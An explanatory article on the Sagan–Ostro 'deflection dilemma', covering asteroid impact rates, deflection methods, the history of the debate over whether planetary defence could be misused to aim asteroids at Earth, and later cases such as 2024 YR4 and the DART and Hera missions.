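# The Sagan–Ostro deflection dilemma: when asteroid defence could be turned against Earth

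## The impact hazard, deflection methods and the origins of the dilemma

The deflection dilemma is that the ability to steer asteroids away from Earth could also be used to steer them towards it. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro gave the problem its best-known form in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994), where they argued that misuse of this ability might be more likely than the natural impacts it was meant to prevent. Assessing their argument requires knowing how often large asteroids hit Earth and how small a push would redirect one.

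### How often asteroids strike, and how hard

A near-Earth object is an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it close to Earth's. Small ones far outnumber large ones because a collision between asteroids leaves many small fragments for every big one. Sagan and Ostro reported the 1994 estimates of about 2,000 Earth-crossing asteroids at least 1 km across, 320,000 at least 100 m across, and 150 million at least 10 m across. An asteroid's chance of hitting Earth doesn't depend on its size, so impacts become rarer with size roughly in proportion to the number of asteroids.

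The planetary scientist Clark Chapman, who took part in much of the early work on the hazard, gave similar intervals in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998). The table combines his figures with Sagan and Ostro's.

| Diameter | Average interval | Expected effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few tens of metres | 1,000 years | Energy of the largest nuclear weapon ever detonated | Sagan and Ostro |
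| 200 m | 10,000 years | Possible effects on global climate | Sagan and Ostro |
| 1 km | 100,000 years | Regional disaster, such as a tsunami | Chapman |
| 2.5 km | 1 million years | Global catastrophe, killing a significant fraction of humanity | Sagan and Ostro |
| 8 to 16 km | 100 million years | Mass extinction | Chapman |

The 200 m row fits badly with Chapman's view that global effects begin somewhat above 1 km. The two sources nearly agree on where catastrophe starts. Sagan and Ostro put the threshold at roughly 1.5 km. An impact by an object that size would probably kill more than a billion people, mostly through the collapse of agriculture. They estimate that such impacts occur every few hundred thousand years, which makes the natural impact risk one in a few thousand per century. The risk from any particular asteroid is far smaller. If 2,000 objects together produce one impact every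 100,000 years, each has about a one in two million chance of hitting in a given century.

The energy of an impact is half the object's mass times its velocity squared. A sphere 1.5 km across has a volume of 1.77 × 10⁹ cubic metres. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), a report on asteroid surveys and defences, used a density of 3.0 grams per cubic centimetre for a rocky asteroid, which gives a mass of 5.3 × 10¹² kg. Sagan and Ostro's typical impact velocity is 20 km per second, so:

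E = ½ × 5.3 × 10¹² kg × (20,000 m/s)² ≈ 1.06 × 10²¹ joules

A megaton, the energy of a million tons of TNT, is 4.18 × 10¹⁵ joules, so the impact energy is about 250,000 megatons. It falls to 160,000 megatons with the density of 1.9 grams per cubic centimetre that the National Research Council used for a porous asteroid. Sagan and Ostro's figure is 100,000 megatons. At 20 km per second, that corresponds to a density of about 1.2, not much denser than water, and Chapman's 30,000 megatons for a 1 km object implies the same density. Sagan and Ostro's figure is therefore on the low side, though by less than a factor of three. It is about 2,000 times the yield of the largest bomb ever detonated.

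### How a small push becomes a miss

An asteroid hits Earth only if both reach the same point at the same time. Earth travels at about 30 km per second and covers its own diameter in seven minutes, so an asteroid that arrives several minutes early or late will usually miss. The efficient way to change its arrival time is to push it forwards or backwards along its orbit years before the predicted impact.

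A forward push gives the object more orbital energy, and so a larger orbit that takes longer to complete. On a nearly circular orbit, raising the speed by a small fraction enlarges the orbit by twice that fraction. The time per orbit grows as the size to the power 3/2, so it rises by three times the fraction. The delay then accumulates on every circuit, and the object, oddly enough, falls behind where it would have been because somebody pushed it forwards. The distance it has slipped by the time it reaches Earth is roughly:

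displacement ≈ 3 × velocity change × lead time

For elongated orbits, the factor of three is only a rough guide, because the effect also depends on where in the orbit the object is pushed. In Time's *Look Out*, Gregory Canavan, a scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, recommended pushing at perihelion, the orbit's closest point to the Sun. The object moves fastest there, so a given velocity change alters its orbital energy most.

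A velocity change of 1 cm per second, applied ten years (3.16 × 10⁸ seconds) before the predicted impact, displaces an object by 3 × 0.01 × 3.16 × 10⁸ metres, or about 9,500 km, which is 1.5 Earth radii. An object heading for the centre of the planet would miss, but only narrowly, since Earth's gravity bends the paths of passing objects inwards. The National Research Council preferred a margin of 15,000 km, close to two and a half Earth radii, and gave the same velocity change and lead time as an order-of-magnitude match. By the formula, 15,000 km needs about 1.6 cm per second over ten years. With only one year's warning it needs about 16 cm per second, which is why warning time matters as much as the power of the rocket.

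The same arithmetic applies to an asteroid that would otherwise narrowly miss Earth. Changing its velocity by a centimetre per second in the right direction, early enough, could make it hit.

### Three ways of pushing

A kinetic impactor is a spacecraft that deflects an object by crashing into it. The asteroid's change in velocity equals the spacecraft's mass divided by the asteroid's mass, multiplied by the collision speed and by a factor for the extra push from rock thrown backwards out of the crater. The National Research Council expected this factor to be between 1 and 10 and regarded it as the main uncertainty. By its estimates, a 5-ton spacecraft arriving at 10 km per second could change the speed of a rocky asteroid 240 m across by 1 cm per second. NASA tried the method on an asteroid in 2022.

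In a stand-off nuclear explosion, a device goes off near the object. Radiation vaporises a thin layer of the surface, which flies off and makes the rest of the body recoil. Simulations in the National Research Council's report produced velocity changes of 0.7 to 2.4 cm per second in an asteroid 1 km across, from payloads of under a ton. A stronger push could break the object up and leave several pieces on course for Earth. Sagan and Ostro thought the only prudent procedure was to "herd" the asteroid with a series of smaller explosions and to measure its orbit after each.

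Slow methods apply a small force for years. The best developed is the gravity tractor, a spacecraft that uses its thrusters to hover beside the asteroid while their mutual gravity pulls the asteroid along. The National Research Council judged that slow methods can be controlled the most accurately but are also the weakest. With 40 years of warning, including ten years of thrust, a 10-ton tractor could deflect objects up to about 100 m across.

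Opinion about which method suits which asteroid has shifted, and the older view influenced the early debate. In *Deflection and fragmentation of near-Earth asteroids* (1992), the geophysicist Thomas Ahrens and the astronomer Alan Harris concluded that an impactor could divert a body of about 100 m, but that for larger ones nuclear explosions seemed the only practical means. So when Sagan took up the subject, defending Earth against a civilisation-threatening asteroid meant sending nuclear weapons into deep space, and the people who knew how to do that worked in weapons laboratories. By 2010 the National Research Council thought kinetic impactors adequate for objects of many hundreds of metres, given decades of warning.

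### The idea before 1994

*Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* (SSSB stands for "small solar system body") traces the worry that asteroid deflection could be turned against Earth to Dandridge Cole, an American aerospace engineer, and his 1964 book with Donald Cox, *Islands in Space: The Challenge of the Planetoids*. Writers often credit Sagan with the idea instead. The study quotes and corrects a 2015 article by Jakub Drmola and Miroslav Mareš, "Revisiting the Deflection Dilemma", which said that possibly the earliest mention was a piece Sagan published in 1992. Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on giving, also published the study as *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, and adds that the prospect was sometimes called "Ivan's Hammer" during the Cold War.

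Cole had raised the matter two years before the book. In a paper to the American Astronautical Society in January 1962, he warned that the Soviet Union might be able to divert an asteroid onto a target on Earth as early as 1970. According to the National Space Society's *Reaching for the High Frontier*, he also suggested that a captured asteroid in Earth orbit could be the ultimate deterrent. The idea that people might aim asteroids at Earth was therefore in print some thirty years before Sagan wrote about it. However, Cole was thinking about the military balance rather than the side effects of planetary defence, for which nobody had yet drawn up a serious plan.

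The first such plan came from a class exercise in 1967, when Paul Sandorff, who taught engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked 21 students to suppose that the asteroid Icarus would hit the Atlantic in 70 weeks and to stop it with existing technology. Degroot (2025), in *The students who developed a plan to stop Armageddon*, describes their answer. Six Saturn V Moon rockets would each carry a 100-megaton hydrogen bomb, and the first bomb would explode about 100 feet from the surface to push Icarus without shattering it. The students put the chance of success at 71 per cent. Icarus passed by harmlessly in 1968, as astronomers had predicted, and governments did nothing with the plan.

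Scientific interest revived around 1980, when the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and their colleagues argued that an asteroid impact had wiped out the dinosaurs. In July 1981 NASA convened a workshop on the impact hazard at Snowmass, Colorado, under the geologist Eugene Shoemaker. The participants discussed nuclear explosives as a defence, but George Wetherill of the Carnegie Institution objected while they were drafting the report. As Chapman tells it, Wetherill feared that advocating nuclear weapons in space, even against asteroids, could destabilise the Cold War. Unlike Cole, he was worried about the bombs themselves and how rivals would interpret them. His objection was one of several causes of delay, and the 90-page draft was never published. Some people later suspected NASA of suppressing it, but Chapman interviewed those involved and concluded that Shoemaker had taken on too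 much work and never finished it.

Congress turned the question into policy. In 1989 an asteroid passed Earth in what NASA, with some exaggeration, called a near miss in a press release. The following year a House committee directed NASA to conduct two studies, one on finding Earth-crossing asteroids faster and one on how to divert or destroy them.

The committee studying detection, led by the astronomer David Morrison, reported in early 1992. It proposed a survey called Spaceguard, a name taken from an Arthur C. Clarke novel, that would use six 2.5-metre telescopes around the world to find 90 per cent of the Earth-crossing asteroids larger than 1 km within 25 years. The survey would have cost $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run. The committee reasoned that most of the objects would turn out to be on safe orbits, so the search alone would remove most of the uncertainty.

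The other study, a workshop held at Los Alamos in January 1992 and closed to the press, was far more contentious. Its prominent participants included Edward Teller, a principal designer of the hydrogen bomb, and his protégé Lowell Wood. Both championed the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan-era plan to shoot down missiles from space. Many of the weapons scientists had based their talks on an analysis by Wood that stressed very small asteroids, for which anti-missile technology seemed well suited. The astronomers replied that objects of that size burn up harmlessly in the atmosphere. Teller also wanted to practise deflecting a real asteroid with a real bomb, which he called "experimentation". Chapman, who was there, asked the organisers to leave his name off the report. Newspapers afterwards asked whether old Cold Warriors were looking for a new enemy now that the Soviet Union was gone.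 Chapman was not a neutral observer, but Sagan and Ostro's later complaint was narrower and easier to check. They said that in three days the workshop had not produced one clear statement that the technology might bring serious dangers of its own.

The public row over Los Alamos drew Sagan in. He had spent the 1980s opposing the Strategic Defense Initiative and had debated Teller before members of Congress on whether a nuclear war would cause a global winter. His article "Between Enemies" appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1992. Chapman recalls that Sagan objected to any weakening of the treaties against nuclear weapons in space, and even wondered whether astronomers should look for asteroids at all, given what the military might do if it found one. Sagan was most disturbed that a system built to protect everybody could give a "madman" the means to bring an asteroid down,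 a new version of the possibility Cole had raised earlier.

In January 1993 the asteroid researcher Tom Gehrels invited both Sagan and Teller to a large conference in Tucson, Arizona. Chapman refers to a debate between them there, though it can hardly have been face to face. Morrison writes in *Carl Sagan & Edward Teller* that they spoke in separate sessions, and that Teller refused to meet Sagan or to write a joint paper with him for the conference book, as the organisers had suggested. Morrison wrote one with Teller instead. Sagan remarked to Morrison at the time on how much he and Teller had in common. Both thought the hazard was real and wanted a survey, but they disagreed about whether to develop and test a defence before anyone had found an asteroid to use it on.

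Sagan found collaborators among people less involved in the Tucson dispute. He worked with Ostro, Harris and Canavan, who was at Los Alamos, on a technical analysis of how easily someone could turn a passing asteroid towards Earth. Sagan and Ostro brought the argument to a wider scientific audience in a letter to *Nature*, *Dangers of asteroid deflection* (1994), followed by a longer essay that summer.

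## Sagan and Ostro's case for waiting

The argument that Sagan and Ostro made for postponing a defence, brief in the letter to *Nature* and fuller in the essay, runs as follows:

1. Any method that can turn an asteroid away from Earth can also turn a harmless one towards it. Targeting takes more effort than deflection, but not orders of magnitude more.
2. The odds of an impact that would disrupt civilisation are about 1 in 5,000 over the next century.
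3. The probability of misuse is unknown, but it is probably higher than that.
4. Once astronomers have surveyed the near-Earth objects, they will probably spot a dangerous one decades or more before it hits.
5. Waiting therefore costs almost nothing in safety, whereas building early adds the risk of misuse.

Sagan and Ostro concluded that governments should pay for the survey now and build a deflection system only when it finds a threatening object. In the extracts from their letter that Stevenson quotes in *Paradoxes of Planetary Defence*, they warned that deflection could otherwise become a "category of danger that dwarfs that posed by the objects themselves".

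Astronomers can estimate the odds of an impact and the likely warning time, but the argument depends most on a judgement about whether people would misuse deflection technology.

### The natural risk

Sagan and Ostro took global impact catastrophes to occur roughly once every 500,000 years, which gives the 1 in 5,000 chance per century. Dividing their guess of 1.5 billion deaths by that interval gives an average of 3,000 deaths a year. Tobacco was then killing about 3 million people a year, and easily preventable diarrhoea and dehydration were killing a similar number of small children. A critic could say that, on this measure, the money would do far more good in anti-smoking campaigns.

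The usual reply is that the end of civilisation is a different kind of loss, which an annual average can't capture. Sagan and Ostro were willing to accept this, but they pointed out that it also applies to other improbable disasters, such as an airborne form of HIV, the release of biological weapons and runaway feedbacks in global warming. Nobody had shown that asteroids were the worst of these over the next few centuries. The same reasoning applies to the misuse of deflection, so anyone who takes a 1 in 5,000 chance of natural catastrophe seriously should take a similar chance of a human-caused one just as seriously.

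Sagan's estimates of the risk vary. In his popular book *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan (1994) put the interval at 200,000 years, or 1 in 2,000 per century, and a few pages later called the risk almost one in a thousand. Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits* reports his estimate as 1 in 10,000 for any 50-year period, which agrees with the essay. Misuse would therefore be the greater danger only if its probability per century exceeded a threshold somewhere between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 1,000.

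### Turning a miss into a hit

The essay's example is 1991 OA, an asteroid about 1 km across. Sagan and Ostro calculated with Harris and Canavan that nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons, which a handful of existing warheads could supply, could put it on course to hit Earth in 2070. Chapman's figure for the impact energy of an object this size is 30,000 megatons, 500 times the energy of the bombs. Sagan suggested naming the asteroid "Eight Ball", since whether it hit or missed would be entirely up to us.

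According to Sagan, 1991 OA will come within 4.5 million km of Earth's orbit. He calls this fifteen times the distance to the Moon, but it is nearer twelve. If changing the asteroid's arrival time could close that gap, the lead-time formula gives a required velocity change of just under 1 metre per second, applied fifty years ahead. A gap between the two orbits themselves would be much harder to close, because the effect of a sideways push doesn't build up with each orbit.

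Even the easier version is hard to reconcile with the claim that targeting isn't orders of magnitude harder than deflection. Given the same fifty years, deflecting an asteroid by 15,000 km takes a velocity change of about 0.3 cm per second, some 300 times less. Sagan and Ostro's claim holds up better for the equipment, since both jobs need the same telescopes, rockets, navigation and warheads. It also holds for a defence that must work at short notice. With only six months' warning, the asteroid cannot complete an orbit, so it drifts by its change in velocity multiplied by the time. Moving it 15,000 km then takes about 1 metre per second, as much as the push for 1991 OA.

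1991 OA is also below Sagan and Ostro's own 1.5 km threshold for a global catastrophe, though it would still devastate a region.

Suitable asteroids were rare in 1994 because astronomers had catalogued so few. Among the roughly 100 known objects of about 1 km, Sagan and Ostro expected only one a century to pass close enough for someone to turn it onto Earth. A complete survey would find an estimated 2,000, twenty times as many, and raise the rate to one every five years. In their essay, they therefore wrote that finding a suitable object, changing its orbit and sending it into Earth might take no more than a few years. In his book, Sagan shortened this to one year, which is hard to reconcile with an average wait of five years for a suitable asteroid.

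The rate is lower for objects large enough to threaten civilisation. The essay's population figures imply that about 800 of the 2,000 are at least 1.5 km across. If these were as easy to move as the smaller ones, a usable one would come by about every twelve years. They would be harder to move, however, because an asteroid 1.5 km across has more than three times the mass of one 1 km across.

### Counting the chances for misuse

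The two men also worked with Harris and Canavan on "The Deflection Dilemma", a chapter in *Hazards Due to Comets and Asteroids*, the 1994 volume that Gehrels edited. It compares how often a deflection system could be misused with how often Earth would need it. According to Ben Harack, who has studied how governments might control asteroid steering, the chapter found that a system able to change an asteroid's velocity by about 1 metre per second would offer about 100 opportunities for misuse for every legitimate use.

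A simple geometrical argument gives a similar number. Suppose the system can displace an asteroid by a distance *d* by the time it reaches Earth, and Earth's capture radius is *b*, meaning that gravity will pull in any asteroid aimed within *b* of the planet's centre unless somebody deflects it. Asteroids aimed farther out, but within *d*, will miss unless somebody makes them hit. If the system can only shift asteroids along their orbits, the candidates lie along a line and the ratio of misuses to uses is about *d*/*b*. If it can shift them equally well in any direction, the candidates fill a circle and the ratio is about (*d*/*b*)².

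The capture radius is larger for slower asteroids, because Earth's gravity has longer to act on them. *Threat Mitigation*, a study of slow deflection methods, gives Earth an effective diameter of 27,600 km for the asteroid Apophis and 15,000 km for another called 2004 VD17. The corresponding radii are 13,800 km and 7,500 km. With a value of 10,000 km and ten years of lead time, the ratios are:

| Velocity change | Displacement (*d*) | Shifts along the orbit only (*d*/*b*) | Shifts in any direction (*d*/*b*)² |
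|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm per second | 9,500 km | about 1 | about 1 |
| 10 cm per second | 95,000 km | about 10 | about 90 |
| 1 metre per second | 950,000 km | about 95 | about 9,000 |

The real ratio should be much closer to the lower figure, because on an orbit like Earth's, a sideways push of 1 metre per second never moves an asteroid more than about 5,000 km from its old path. The lower figure also agrees with Harack's ratio of 100 to 1.

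The squared ratio does apply to asteroids that pass Earth naturally, since they can miss on any side. Sagan and Ostro expected astronomers to see thousands of objects pass closer than the Moon before finding one about to hit. The Moon's distance is about 51 times the smaller capture radius, and 51 squared is about 2,600.

The ratio depends heavily on the strength of the system. One that could change an asteroid's speed by only 1 cm per second, with ten years to work in, would have about as many legitimate uses as misuses. The danger comes from extra strength, which a defence needs only if it must act late. By Harack's account, the four therefore concluded only that it would be imprudent for now to build a system strong enough to deflect an asteroid at a few days' notice.

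A hundred opportunities for misuse don't make misuse a hundred times as likely as a natural impact, because someone has to decide to turn an asteroid onto Earth and then succeed, while an asteroid already on a collision course will hit unless somebody acts. Suppose eight usable asteroids of at least 1.5 km come by each century. Misuse would then exceed a natural risk of 1 in 5,000 if the chance of someone successfully using each asteroid were more than 1 in 40,000. Sagan and Ostro evidently thought the chance was above this low threshold, but they never estimated it, and it can't be worked out from the number of asteroids.

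### Who might do it, and who might stop them

Sagan and Ostro answered the common objection that only a madman would misuse such a technology by pointing out that madmen have governed modern industrial states. In early 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany, including what its people would need to survive, because he thought the survivors inferior to the dead. The threat of nuclear retaliation would probably not have stopped such a man, and Sagan thought it might even have encouraged him. The essay's other examples of people who could make the technology dangerous include a religious fanatic who wants to hasten the Day of Judgment, a victim of ethnic violence bent on revenge, and technicians who are careless with the controls.

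Most of these people wouldn't need the asteroid to hit a particular place. This matters because Sagan and Ostro worried less about asteroids as weapons of war than about indiscriminate mass murder. Whether asteroids would be useful to an army is a separate question.

The Hitler example has an obvious weakness, which Sagan raised himself. German troops didn't carry out the orders to burn Paris and lay waste to Germany. An asteroid attack would need many people to prepare warheads, steer spacecraft and check the orbit after each explosion, and surely one of them would refuse. Sagan replied by imagining a confident totalitarian state that tells its staff an asteroid is about to hit Earth and they must deflect it in secret to avoid a panic. Each of them sees only part of the operation, and they all believe they are saving the world. The scenario is speculative, but it identifies a problem particular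 to this technology, which is that an attack and a defence would look much the same to the people carrying them out.

On the risk of accidents, Sagan cited past official assurances of safety. A year before the Chernobyl disaster, a Soviet deputy minister estimated that such an event would happen once in 100,000 years on average. A year before *Challenger* was lost, NASA's contractors estimated 10,000 years for a catastrophic failure of the space shuttle. Sagan was especially worried by proposals to bring metal-rich asteroids into Earth orbit for mining. In one version, the asteroid would slow down by passing through the atmosphere, with very little margin for error.

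Sagan and Ostro considered several safeguards and trusted none of them:

- **Watching the asteroid.** Many countries would presumably be tracking 1991 OA in 2070, but they might not share all their data on its orbit.
- **Detecting the explosions.** Herding an asteroid takes many blasts, which others might notice before the job was finished. But somebody would have to pay for monitoring out to 300 million km from Earth, and an attacker might hide the flashes behind the asteroid itself.
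- **Spreading the technology.** If many countries had it, one could in theory undo another's misuse. Sagan and Ostro called this wildly unrealistic, and Sagan added that a rival's capability hardly deters someone who wants a global catastrophe anyway.
- **Giving control to the United Nations.** They thought this equally unrealistic in the politics of the time.

They also expected a standing fleet of nuclear-armed interceptors to alarm other countries even if no one misused it. Supporters of asteroid defence would want to revise the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, and Sagan feared that a looser treaty would make governments less watchful about warheads put in space to attack other countries.

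Sagan and Ostro thought that many nations might be able to find, reach and move asteroids within a few decades, because rockets, telescopes and nuclear weapons were improving or spreading for reasons unrelated to asteroid defence. That makes misuse more plausible, but it also limits what waiting could achieve, because most of the necessary technology would still be available even if a government declined to build a deflection system.

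### What waiting would cost

The case for delay depends on long warning times. A large asteroid on a collision course will usually pass near Earth's orbit many times before it hits, so a thorough survey should find it decades or even centuries ahead. A defence built after such a discovery would probably be cheaper and safer than one designed in 1994.

A House committee had already drafted legislation for the survey in July 1994, the week that fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter. It would require NASA to find every Earth-approaching object larger than 1 km by 2005.

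Waiting adds little risk from asteroids, but more from comets. Long-period comets, which come from far beyond the planets, give only a few months' warning and can release up to ten times as much energy as asteroids of the same size. Sagan and Ostro thought that comets of all kinds might make up as much as a quarter of the serious hazard, or about a 1 in 20,000 chance per century on their figures. They reasonably accepted this risk because a defence against long-period comets was probably unaffordable and would bring worse dangers.

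Chapman favoured the same policy in 1998, but for a different reason. He believed that a better search was worth its cost and that keeping defences ready on the launch pad was not, because diseases, accidents and wars deserved more urgent attention. One can therefore accept Sagan and Ostro's proposal without sharing their estimate of how likely people are to misuse deflection technology.

The survey itself also worried Sagan because it would produce a list of potential weapons and might frighten the public. He imagined maps of 30,000 orbits around Earth, ten times the number of stars visible on a clear night, and voters demanding protection from threats that didn't exist. That pressure could bring about the deflection system he wanted to postpone. He called asteroid surveillance "a kind of booby trap", but he still supported it and wanted accurate orbits and honest explanations to the public.

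### The marsh of Camarina

Sagan illustrated the case for waiting with a parable from ancient Sicily. Colonists from Syracuse founded the city of Camarina in 598 BC. When disease broke out a generation or two later, the citizens blamed a nearby marsh and planned to drain it. An oracle told them to wait. They drained it anyway and the disease stopped, but the marsh had also been keeping out their enemies, who by then included Syracuse. In 552 BC a Syracusan army marched across the dry ground, killed everyone and razed the city. Sagan told the story in *Pale Blue Dot* and, as Morrison recalls, in *Parade*, a magazine with millions of readers.

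Sagan's comparison of the marsh to the cloud of near-Earth asteroids is loose, because asteroids don't protect anyone. If anything corresponds to the marsh, it is our inability to steer them.

Sagan thought delay offered a way out of the dilemma, because the technology could be misused soon after it existed, while a large natural impact was probably a very long way off. He wrote that moving too quickly might destroy humanity, but moving too slowly surely would. He envisaged robots and then people visiting asteroids without altering their orbits. Later, engineers would practise doing so on non-metallic asteroids less than 100 metres across, starting with small explosions. By the twenty-second century they might be moving small worlds around the solar system, and a defence against large objects would develop from that experience as governments added safeguards.

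Sagan and Ostro's essay ties the start of development to the discovery of a threatening object. In the book, Sagan would begin once the potential for misuse was much lower, even if astronomers had found nothing. The essay's rule is easier to apply, because astronomers can tell whether an object is on a collision course, but nobody has a test for whether world politics have become trustworthy. The book's rule would give engineers some practice before an emergency. The two rules could conflict if a threat appeared while politics were still dangerous. Sagan presumed that no government would then let a treaty stop it from acting.

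Sagan extended the reasoning to any other civilisation in the galaxy. Asteroids and comets are left over from the formation of planets, so inhabited worlds around other stars should face impacts too. Their inhabitants would eventually have to unite politically and learn to move these bodies, or die out. Ostro and Sagan (1998) returned to the subject in *Cosmic Collisions and Galactic Civilizations*, published after Sagan's death. How long a civilisation could safely wait would depend on its planetary system. Sagan cited Wetherill's calculation that Earth might receive hundreds or thousands of times as many comets if Jupiter had never formed. With impacts that frequent, waiting a century or two to build a defence would be much riskier.

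## The case for preparing defences and doubting asteroid weapons

Critics of the proposal to wait argue that warnings may be short, that hitting Earth with an asteroid is much harder than making one miss, and that asteroids would make poor weapons.

### The case for early tests

Canavan, Teller's ally in calling for early tests, set out the engineering reasons in a talk in February 1994. In *What Can We Do About It?*, Canavan (1994) argued that existing telescopes, guidance systems and rockets could handle most of an interception, but that the main unknown was how an asteroid would respond to the blow. Several uncertainties about nuclear explosions, such as how much of a stand-off blast goes into pushing the asteroid, might each change the result by a factor of ten. An impactor might push an irregular asteroid in the wrong direction. Canavan concluded that engineers could not specify a defence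 to better than a factor of ten until they had run experiments in space. He knew that people were reluctant to propose nuclear tests, and suggested that tests with kinetic impactors could provide interim data.

He also estimated what a defence was worth by multiplying the frequency of impacts by the area they would damage and the value of that area. He put expected losses at roughly $100 million a year from asteroids between 250 m and 2 km across, mostly through tsunamis, and $500 million a year from larger ones. He judged that a defence costing $50 million to $100 million a year would therefore pay for itself. If defences cost a hundred times his nominal figure, only a $10 million programme against small metallic asteroids would still pay for itself.

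Canavan's calculation includes no cost for misuse, although he worked with Sagan and Ostro on "The Deflection Dilemma" at about the same time. The two positions are compatible because experiments don't require a standing arsenal. Sagan and Ostro could reply that a warning of several decades leaves time to experiment after the threat is found. That is a good argument against early nuclear tests, which would create the capability they feared, but a weaker one against a single test with a small impactor, which adds little to anyone's power to move a large asteroid.

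### Short warnings and asteroid 2024 YR4

Long-period comets give only months of warning. Kendal (2026), who wants international agreements on planetary defence ready in advance, cites a comet with a nucleus about 5 km across that would have been an existential threat if it had hit Earth. Sagan and Ostro had accepted this risk. Canavan's talk gives them some support, since he admitted that nobody had a payload suitable even for scouting fast objects on steeply tilted orbits.

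Asteroids usually allow more time, but certainty can come late. Barbee, Bruck Syal and colleagues, in *Options and uncertainties in planetary defense*, studied the response time for NASA and the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. Without radar observations, they write, astronomers might put the probability of an impact at 60 to 80 per cent after years of tracking, and reach certainty less than a year before it happens. Deflecting a large asteroid can also take many launches. For one like Bennu, about 500 m across, their cases include 17 impactors of about 8 tons each, launched up to 25 years ahead, and 29 launches of a rocket about twice as powerful with ten years' lead. The warning would have to come even earlier to leave time to build the spacecraft.

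Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024. On 27 January 2025 its probability of hitting Earth in 2032 passed 1 per cent. Space Daily (2026), in *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold*, reports that the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the UN its first formal warning two days later. The probability peaked at more than 3 per cent, but such a rise is normal even for a harmless object. Each observation shrinks the region through which the asteroid might pass, so Earth takes up a growing share of that region for as long as it remains inside.

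Further observations removed the risk to Earth but not to the Moon, where the probability of an impact reached 4.3 per cent, according to Parolari (2026) in *Un asteroide de 60 metros volverá a acercarse en 2032*. In February 2026, observations by the James Webb Space Telescope ruled out an impact on either body for at least 100 years, as Farnocchia (2026) notes in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*.

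Telescopes therefore resolved the case without any deflection system, much as Sagan and Ostro would have hoped. But the case also shows a gap in their rule, which is to start building when astronomers find a threatening object. The rule doesn't specify how probable an impact must be. If a government acts at 3 per cent, the impact it prepares for would happen only about one time in thirty, but waiting for certainty may leave it less than a year to respond.

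Suppose 2024 YR4 had been on course for Earth. It returns roughly every four years, so an obvious time to deflect it would have been 2028, four years before impact. By the lead-time formula, moving it 15,000 km would then require changing its velocity by about 4 cm per second. For a rocky body 61 m across, that is also roughly the escape velocity, the speed at which debris leaves for good. Barbee and colleagues warn that a push of this size will very likely break an asteroid up, even if no one intends it. 2024 YR4 may be tougher than most, since it spins once every 19 minutes, fast enough to fling loose rubble off its surface. If planners doubted it was tough enough, the study's remaining options were a nuclear device strong enough to scatter the whole body in small fragments, or disaster management on the ground.

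Sagan and Ostro wrote mainly about kilometre-sized objects. At 20 km per second, 2024 YR4 would release about 17 megatons of energy, similar to the energy released by the asteroid that exploded over Tunguska in Siberia in 1908. *Space Weapons, Earth Wars*, a RAND report by Preston, Johnson and colleagues (2002), cites an estimate that the Tunguska explosion could have caused 500,000 casualties if it had happened over a European city. That would be a terrible loss, but civilisation would survive it.

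The difference in size between asteroids that threaten cities and those that threaten everybody also weakens the dilemma. An asteroid 1.5 km across has about 15,000 times the mass of 2024 YR4. An impact that would change 2024 YR4's velocity by 4 cm per second would shift the larger asteroid by only about 2.5 km over ten years. A government could therefore keep a few impactors ready to protect cities without gaining the power to direct an asteroid that threatens everybody at Earth. Nuclear devices kept for the same purpose would be harder to justify, since several could together move much larger objects.

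Some small asteroids arrive with almost no warning. In 1996 astronomers spotted one more than 100 m across just four days before it passed at slightly more than the Moon's distance. RAND estimated its potential impact at 100 megatons and thought that only a nuclear weapon ready for launch could do anything in so short a time, with uncertain results. "The Deflection Dilemma" called this kind of system imprudent. Better telescopes would reduce the need for it by finding such asteroids earlier.

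### Hitting is harder than missing

Sagan and Ostro conceded that steering an asteroid into Earth takes more effort than deflecting one away. The space writer James Oberg thought the difference large enough to make Sagan's scenarios implausible, according to the political scientist Daniel Deudney, whom Founders Pledge quotes. Founders Pledge argues that a defender only has to make the asteroid miss Earth, while an attacker has to hit it, and Earth is a tiny target in the space around it. A system good enough for deflection may therefore be useless for targeting.

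If an asteroid is going to miss Earth by 100 Earth radii, or 638,000 km, an attacker has to move it that far and bring it within Earth's capture radius of about 10,000 km. The push must therefore be accurate to 1.6 per cent, or 1 per cent if one ignores Earth's gravity. A defender who aims for a miss of 15,000 km can fall a third short of that distance and still succeed. The table adds RAND's figures for hitting a particular place.

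| Task | Largest tolerable error in the push |
|---|---|
| Make an asteroid miss, aiming for 15,000 km | One third too weak, or almost any excess |
| Hit Earth from 100 Earth radii off course | 1 to 1.6 per cent |
| Hit Earth with 1991 OA, from 4.5 million km off course | 0.2 per cent |
| Damage a particular large target, such as a city | 0.01 per cent |
| Hit within a few kilometres of a chosen point | 0.001 per cent |

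NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) shows how far a single impact falls short of this accuracy. In September 2022, a spacecraft of about 600 kg struck Dimorphos, a small asteroid orbiting a larger one, Didymos. Nautilus reports that the collision shortened Dimorphos's 12-hour orbit by 32 minutes. The guidance was excellent, but the extra push from ejected rock was hard to determine. DART's scientists put the momentum enhancement factor, which accounts for this push, at about 3.6, with a range of 2.2 to 4.9 because they did not know Dimorphos's density. With that much uncertainty, an attacker trying to redirect an asteroid that would otherwise miss Earth by 100 Earth radii could still miss by nearly 40.

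Measuring the effect was a principal goal of both DART and its European successor, Hera, according to Lu's *Understanding What it Takes to Divert Asteroids* (2019). *Hera rejoint Didymos* (Rêves d'Espace, 2026) reported Hera's arrival at Didymos on 7 November 2026. The probe began its survey from 25 to 30 km away, according to *Hera spacecraft in 'rectangular orbit' around target asteroids*, from the European Space Agency (ESA). DART turned the entire side of Dimorphos that faces Didymos into a flattened crater, pictured in ESA's *Hera's asteroid shows its crater face*. Hera's data should greatly improve our understanding of the push on Dimorphos, but another asteroid may have a different structure and respond differently.

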